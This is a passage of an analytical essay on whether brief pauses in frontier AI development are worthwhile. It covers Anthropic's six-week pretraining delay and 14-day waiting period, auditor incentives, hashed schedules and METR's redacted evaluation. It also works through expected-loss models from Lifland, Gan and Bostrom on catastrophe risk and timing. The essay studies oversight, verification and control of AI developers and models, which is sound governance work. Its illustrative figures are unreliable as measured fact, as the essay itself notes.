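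A safety announcement that costs little and that nobody checks could attract less trustworthy AI companies in the same way. The analogy is weaker for Anthropic's delay, since moving over a hundred employees costs far more than a seal. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat Edelman's comparison, and several of the pauses followed incidents, so a company that paused would look less safe than one that had hidden its problems. Edelman showed that the seal was poor evidence of a site's trustworthiness, but he didn't measure how many visitors it misled, which is the part of the false-assurance claim that most needs support.

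Paying for an inspection doesn't guarantee an honest one either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013) that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a randomised experiment, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

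The same reforms might help with auditors of AI companies, but a judgement about a model's alignment is much harder to recheck than a chimney reading, which a second inspector can repeat with another probe. These auditors could therefore be wrong for longer before anyone noticed.

### Alarm instead of calm

Amodei's September call to slow down and OpenAI's pause didn't lull everyone in the autumn of 2026. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Nolan also reports that, days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Both events came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they aren't reactions to it.

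The delay also didn't satisfy the people who had wanted one. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough, and Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". The essay itself seems unlikely to reassure anyone, since Amodei calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and asks for a law that would let the government block his own company's models.

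However, almost all of these people follow AI closely. False assurance is more likely among people who saw a headline and moved on, and whose views don't appear in newsletters. One group could easily be alarmed while the other is complacent, and the complacent group might include lawmakers.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a September article from The Conversation, argues that a slowdown could help the leading companies by delaying strict legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban artificial superintelligence. That was conjecture, but a draft bill makes it worth taking seriously. Tech Trenches describes the 37-page draft, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and which leaked in October. Under the draft, a judge could have halted a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an imminent, large-scale threat,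 meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting.

If the delay persuaded legislators to trust Anthropic and pass something like that draft instead of a stronger law, it would create false assurance with large consequences. There is no sign of this so far. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state laws, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

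### Making a restart harder to misread

Anthropic could have answered the question about its original start date in advance. Before each large run, a company could give an outside evaluator a dated copy of its schedule. For more public proof that keeps its plans private, it could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. When the company later released the schedule, anyone could recompute the hash and check that the text had not changed. The company would have to commit to a single schedule for each run, because otherwise it could publish hashes of several and later reveal the most flattering one.

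An embedded evaluator could also use the company's computing records to check when pretraining began and whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day waiting period, which exempts work on alignment and security. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs use the new model.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that an outsider with good access can produce uncomfortable findings even when the company invited it in. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect dangerous capabilities sooner. He also quotes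 METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

But the public couldn't check most of the reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae adds that readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't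 discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

An evaluator's name can also reassure people too much. METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading labs and would raise the alarm if it saw something worrying. The post repeats METR's earlier warning that evaluators could not reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing some further training of it themselves. Someone who heard only that outsiders had tested GPT-4 would not have known about these limits.

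Publishing a list of what nobody tested would help here, and McCandlish's argument for secrecy hardly applies to it. A rival learns little about faster training from reading that a company ran out of time to test long sessions, or that a repair has been in use for only four days. When Anthropic makes its decision in January, it could publish such a list with the original schedule and a description of any unfinished security work. Its embedded evaluators could add, in their own words, whether anyone asked them if the work should resume, and what they answered.

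## What is a brief pause worth if it cannot establish safety?

A pause can be worthwhile even if the company restarts on schedule without proof that its model is safe. In the earlier worked example, a 5% chance of losing 100 units gave an expected loss of 5 units from resuming. If engineers spend six weeks fixing faults and lower that chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to 3 units. The pause is still a rubber stamp in the strict sense, because the company was always going to resume, but it is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss of less than 2 units.

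Bostrom (2026) separates the same two benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Safety work can make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and it can show people how dangerous the system is. Only the first benefit remains if nobody changes their plans.

The benefits of the test and the repair overlap, so they can't just be added together. The better test in the worked example, which caught half of unsafe models, was worth about 1.8 units before any repair. Once the repair has cut the risk to 3%, the test is worth only about 0.9, because there is less danger left to find. Together, the test and the repair lower the expected loss from 5 to about 2.1. This calculation omits another benefit of the test, that a failure can show engineers what to repair.

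### Repairs that need a halt

A critic could reply that the company might have fixed the same faults while it kept training. The benefit of the pause is then only the further reduction in risk it made possible. If engineers could have lowered the risk to 3.5% without stopping, the pause added half a unit.

But continuing to train while repairing a known fault has its own risk. Suppose an open route to the internet creates a 0.2% chance each week of an incident that causes the full loss of 100. Six weeks of repairs would then add about 1.2 units of expected loss, which a pause would avoid even if the repairs were identical. This is the best argument for pausing after an incident like OpenAI's in September, when the fault was dangerous only while models were running.

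Anthropic's delay followed no incident, so it needs a different justification. Finishing security work before pretraining protects the new model's weights from the first day. If the company finished that work six weeks into the run, thieves would have had six weeks to copy a partly trained model. That is a decent reason to do the work first, but it doesn't explain why six weeks would be enough.

A halt also helps investigators find out what went wrong. They can reproduce a failure before anyone changes the training environment, and the engineers who built it have time to answer questions. Other developers may benefit more than the company that stopped. If five companies share a flaw that gives each an expected loss of 0.4 units, a published explanation could prevent 2 units of loss in total, but the company that paused would get only a fifth of that benefit, so it would tend to investigate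 less thoroughly than everyone else would like.

### How many days a pause buys

People often defend pauses as a way to gain time. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain, and Lifland published the results on 1 December 2026. The two milestones in the estimates are a superhuman AI researcher, which works at the level of the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. "Takeoff" here means the period of fast progress in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

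| Measure | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period | Kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | In force from January 2027 for every incremental model improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

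These figures are medians. Lifland says the estimates for the longest waiting period have wide distributions and rest on generous assumptions. He also thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even if the true effect were twice the estimate, six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

Amodei seems to expect a larger effect. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, he wrote in a note to his essay that smaller-scale work would let Anthropic recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. By contrast, if dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 or 3 days late, the company recovers about 94% of the six weeks. The two claims may be about different things. Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors, and a product can come out weeks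 late without delaying more distant milestones by nearly as much.

### Why continuing research shrinks a training delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which the length of task that AI can complete depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as researchers run experiments. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. Delaying one pretraining run slows neither compute growth nor algorithmic progress, because the company keeps buying chips and running experiments while the run waits.

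Suppose training compute doubles every six months and algorithms keep improving at the threefold annual rate mentioned earlier. A run that starts six weeks late could then use about a third more effective computing power than one that started on schedule, so the company would get a better model, though later.

The main permanent loss from a brief pause is the help that the new model would have given the developer's researchers in the meantime. If that model would have made research 6% faster, going six weeks without it would set progress back by about two and a half days. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an estimate as low as the AI Futures Project's could be right. The loss would grow once AI did most of the research, because each new model would then speed up research by much more.

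A waiting period acts directly on this loop and applies again with every new model. A 14-day wait kept up throughout takeoff therefore gains several times as much time as a six-week pretraining delay, which happens only once.

In the estimates, a waiting period delays the automation of AI research by about the length of the period, and the later milestone by nearly twice that, presumably because slower research at one stage delays every later stage. Amodei would let a government agency extend the period well beyond 90 days, and Lifland also wants it to be longer. But if only one company observed it, a competitor could still reach both milestones at the original time.

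A waiting period has a second advantage. Anthropic's version exempts alignment and security work, so staff can spend two weeks using the newest model to look for flaws before anyone uses it to make a more capable one. During a pretraining delay, they have only the old models.

### What the extra time is worth

Extra days are valuable only if somebody uses them to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this into a formula. The net value of pausing for a month is

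*v* = *mA* − *w*

where *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. If *m* is zero, because nobody does any safety research, the pause only makes things worse. The world spends longer with the current model and faces the next one no better prepared.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, and puts the chance of catastrophe over the next 18 months at 75% if development continues at full speed. Nobody has measured this risk or the productivity of safety research. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the productivity to the group's judgements.

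By this formula, a six-week halt to all capability research at the very start, with the freed computing power going to safety, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 66%. A delay of two and a half days, which could be reported under the same headline, would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point if safety research continued at its usual level.

The figures also depend on when the pause happens. At the usual level of safety research, an extra month of pause stops being worthwhile about 16 months in, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little of the hazard is still ahead. An earlier pause protects more of the period that follows, if what researchers learn from it still applies to later models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best start for a 12-month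 pause moves from the first month to the tenth.

### Pause now, or save it for later?

The surgical pause in *Pause For Thought* would come just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models. People who want to wait often add that companies and voters will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing. If a developer uses up that tolerance while models are fairly harmless, it may not be able to pause again, and the public may turn against safety measures in general.

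Those who want a pause as soon as possible doubt that anyone could pick the best moment for it. Stopping takes time, and AI would keep advancing while governments negotiated. Researchers also can't tell exactly how dangerous new models are, so by the time everyone agrees that one is dangerous, it may be too late to start organising a pause.

They also think that pausing once makes it easier to pause again. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and seeing one happen might change their minds. A first pause would also leave some working systems for pausing in place, and it seems unwise to attempt something this important for the first time in an emergency.

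Governments learned a lot about vaccines and lockdowns during the pandemic, but their restrictions in 2020 also created organised opposition to future ones. A first AI pause probably helps a second one only if people think afterwards that it was fair and achieved something. A pause of one training run should provoke less opposition than a lockdown, because most people wouldn't notice it. For the same reason, it might not persuade many of them that a larger pause is possible.

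Rehearsing an emergency halt can be worth a good deal even if the chance of needing one is small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will need a halt to prevent the loss of 100 units, and rehearsal raises the chance that the halt works from 50% to 60%. The rehearsal is then worth 1 unit, half as much as the repair that lowers the risk from 5% to 3%.

What the company learns depends on what it stops. During OpenAI's summer restrictions, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, which anyone planning a longer halt would need to know. Postponing a run that hasn't started gives the company less practice, because nobody has to shut anything down. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is useful practice for a longer one. That seems right, because staff will have to decide which uses of a new model count as capability research.

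A developer may not have to choose a single moment to pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early pause could be wasted, because nobody knows when the critical period will come, and could also stop people from learning when it is. It favors adjustable brakes, such as a cap on computing power that rises at a rate regulators can change. A waiting period that an agency can lengthen is a brake of this kind.

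### Bostrom's short final pause

Bostrom makes the most detailed case for a late, brief pause. He considers only the interests of people alive today and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, but might live about 1,400 years with it, because medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, an immediate launch would increase life expectancy as long as it had less than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

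Waiting can still be better than launching at once. If safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose safety work halves the risk every year. At an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is about two and a half years. At 5%, it is about seven months. Below about 3.4%, it is best not to wait at all. A wait of six weeks or less is ideal only if the initial risk happens to lie between 3.4% and 3.7%, so steady progress hardly ever justifies a very short pause.

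Bostrom therefore relies on safety progress being uneven. Once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can study it directly and use it to help with safety work. He expects very rapid safety gains for weeks or months, slower but still fast gains for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years.

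In one version of the model, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten. Even tests this weak are useful, because the best policy launches sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge will let the results affect their decision. He agrees with the critics on this point. A final pause that ended on a fixed date would lose the value that comes from testing.

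His argument gives little support to a delay before pretraining. He recommends pausing after a system is finished but before it is fully deployed, whereas Anthropic paused before there was a new model to study. He also warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

The narrow scope of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic expects people to quote the surgery metaphor as if it settled the policy question, even though the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

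The omission greatly affects how long a pause should be. Anyone who also counts future generations has far more to lose from extinction and comparatively little from waiting. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on that view if they made extinction less likely. The first months of a final pause would still be the most productive because early gains are rapid, but that would be a weaker reason to end the pause there.

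### Showing that a developer is serious

Other people can also learn something about a developer or government from its decision to pause. Lifland hopes an American pause would help bring China to the negotiating table, but would resume as slowly as possible without losing if the talks failed and China were determined to race.

A pause signals seriousness only if an unserious actor would be unlikely to pause. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government wants a deal. If 80% of serious governments would pause, but so would 60% of unserious ones, a pause raises that chance to only 36%. If just 10% of unserious governments would pause, the chance rises to 77%. An unserious developer could easily copy a measure that delays progress by two or three days. A halt to all research would be much harder to fake, but few companies would do it alone. Anthropic also can't commit the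 American government to anything.

A smaller pause may do more to influence other companies. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If this worked for waiting periods, a 14-day experiment at one company could become normal across the industry. But companies can copy a practice in name only, and they could easily weaken a waiting period by deciding that most of their new models aren't significantly more capable.

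### The jump afterwards

According to the overhang argument, AI will jump ahead when a pause ends because chips will have kept improving. *Pause For Thought* argues that such a jump is dangerous because researchers would lose the chance to find and fix problems in each model before they face a much stronger one.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* replies that a jump requires the restriction to end suddenly and progress to be able to catch up with where it would have been. A restart in stages would weaken the first condition. The second depends on what continued during the pause, because chips that nobody ordered and experiments that nobody ran can't contribute to a jump.

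At the growth rates used above, effective computing power would grow by only a third in six weeks, but by a factor of about 3.5 in six months and 144 in two years, if the company kept buying chips and improving its algorithms throughout. A jump of a third seems manageable, so this objection applies mostly to longer pauses that stop only training.

The more a developer catches up in a sudden jump after a pause, the less of its lead it loses for good. Critics who combine the overhang argument with the complaint that a pause permanently gives up the lead are therefore making two claims that weaken each other, though both can be true to some extent. The AI Futures estimate implies that Anthropic would catch up almost completely after its delay, so the delay should reduce its lead only slightly and provide little extra time.

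### Lost benefits and political credit

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, postponing it by two and a half days would lead to about 425,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. A six-week postponement would have to lower it by about 0.09 points. These calculations overstate how many deaths waiting would cause, because no technology would prevent every death on its first day. They also count only people alive now.

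Even so, the required reductions in risk are small. Anyone who thinks AI has a serious chance of killing everyone could accept a brief pause that lowered that chance only slightly. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that six weeks of safety work would achieve nothing, could reasonably refuse.

Political credit is harder to measure. A developer that pauses and finds nothing may have more trouble getting its board or investors to agree to another pause. A pause that fixes a demonstrated fault should use up less credit than one that responds to a general worry, because the company can show what it fixed. If the company instead presents the restart as proof of safety and something then goes wrong, people may trust the next pause less, even if it is a better one.

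### When a brief pause is the right length

Gan's formula gives surprisingly little support for brief pauses. If safety research reduces risk at a steady rate and the first month of a pause is worth having, a longer pause is worth more, so the best length is either zero or as long as the developer's lead allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts that limit at about 12 months, after which a follower would overtake a leader that stopped alone. That is much longer than six weeks, though the figure largely reflects the model's assumption about how fast the follower catches up.

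A brief pause can be better than either no pause or a longer one if most of the benefit comes early. Suppose six weeks of repairs cut the risk from 5% to 3%, twelve weeks cut it to 2.8%, and a year cuts it to 2.5%. Each week of pausing subtracts 0.2 units from the gain. The table shows the net gain compared with no pause.

| Case | Six weeks | Twelve weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 100 units if the model is unsafe | +0.8 | −0.2 | −7.9 |
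| The same, but half of each reduction was possible without stopping | −0.2 | −1.3 | −9.2 |
| Loss of 1,000 units | +18.8 | +19.6 | +14.6 |
| Loss of 1,000 units, and a year cuts the risk to 1% | +18.8 | +19.6 | +29.6 |

Six weeks is the best choice only in the first row. If the engineers could have made half the improvement without stopping, not pausing is better. With a loss of 1,000, even small further reductions justify a longer pause, and if a year of research could solve most of the problem, a year-long pause is best.

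A brief pause makes most sense when engineers know how to fix a specific fault but can't do so safely while work continues, and when extending the pause would achieve much less. The remaining risk must also be small enough, or the downsides of waiting large enough, that reducing the risk further doesn't justify a longer pause. People who believe the next model could kill everyone will rarely think this last condition is met, which is largely why Lifland and others want a much longer halt.

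A company that isn't sure which row it is in has another reason to start with six weeks. It can extend a short pause if the repairs go badly or reveal a worse problem, but it can't recover the time from a long pause that proved unnecessary. The option to extend has value only if the company would use it, so the company should keep the staff and computing power for the extra work available until it has decided.
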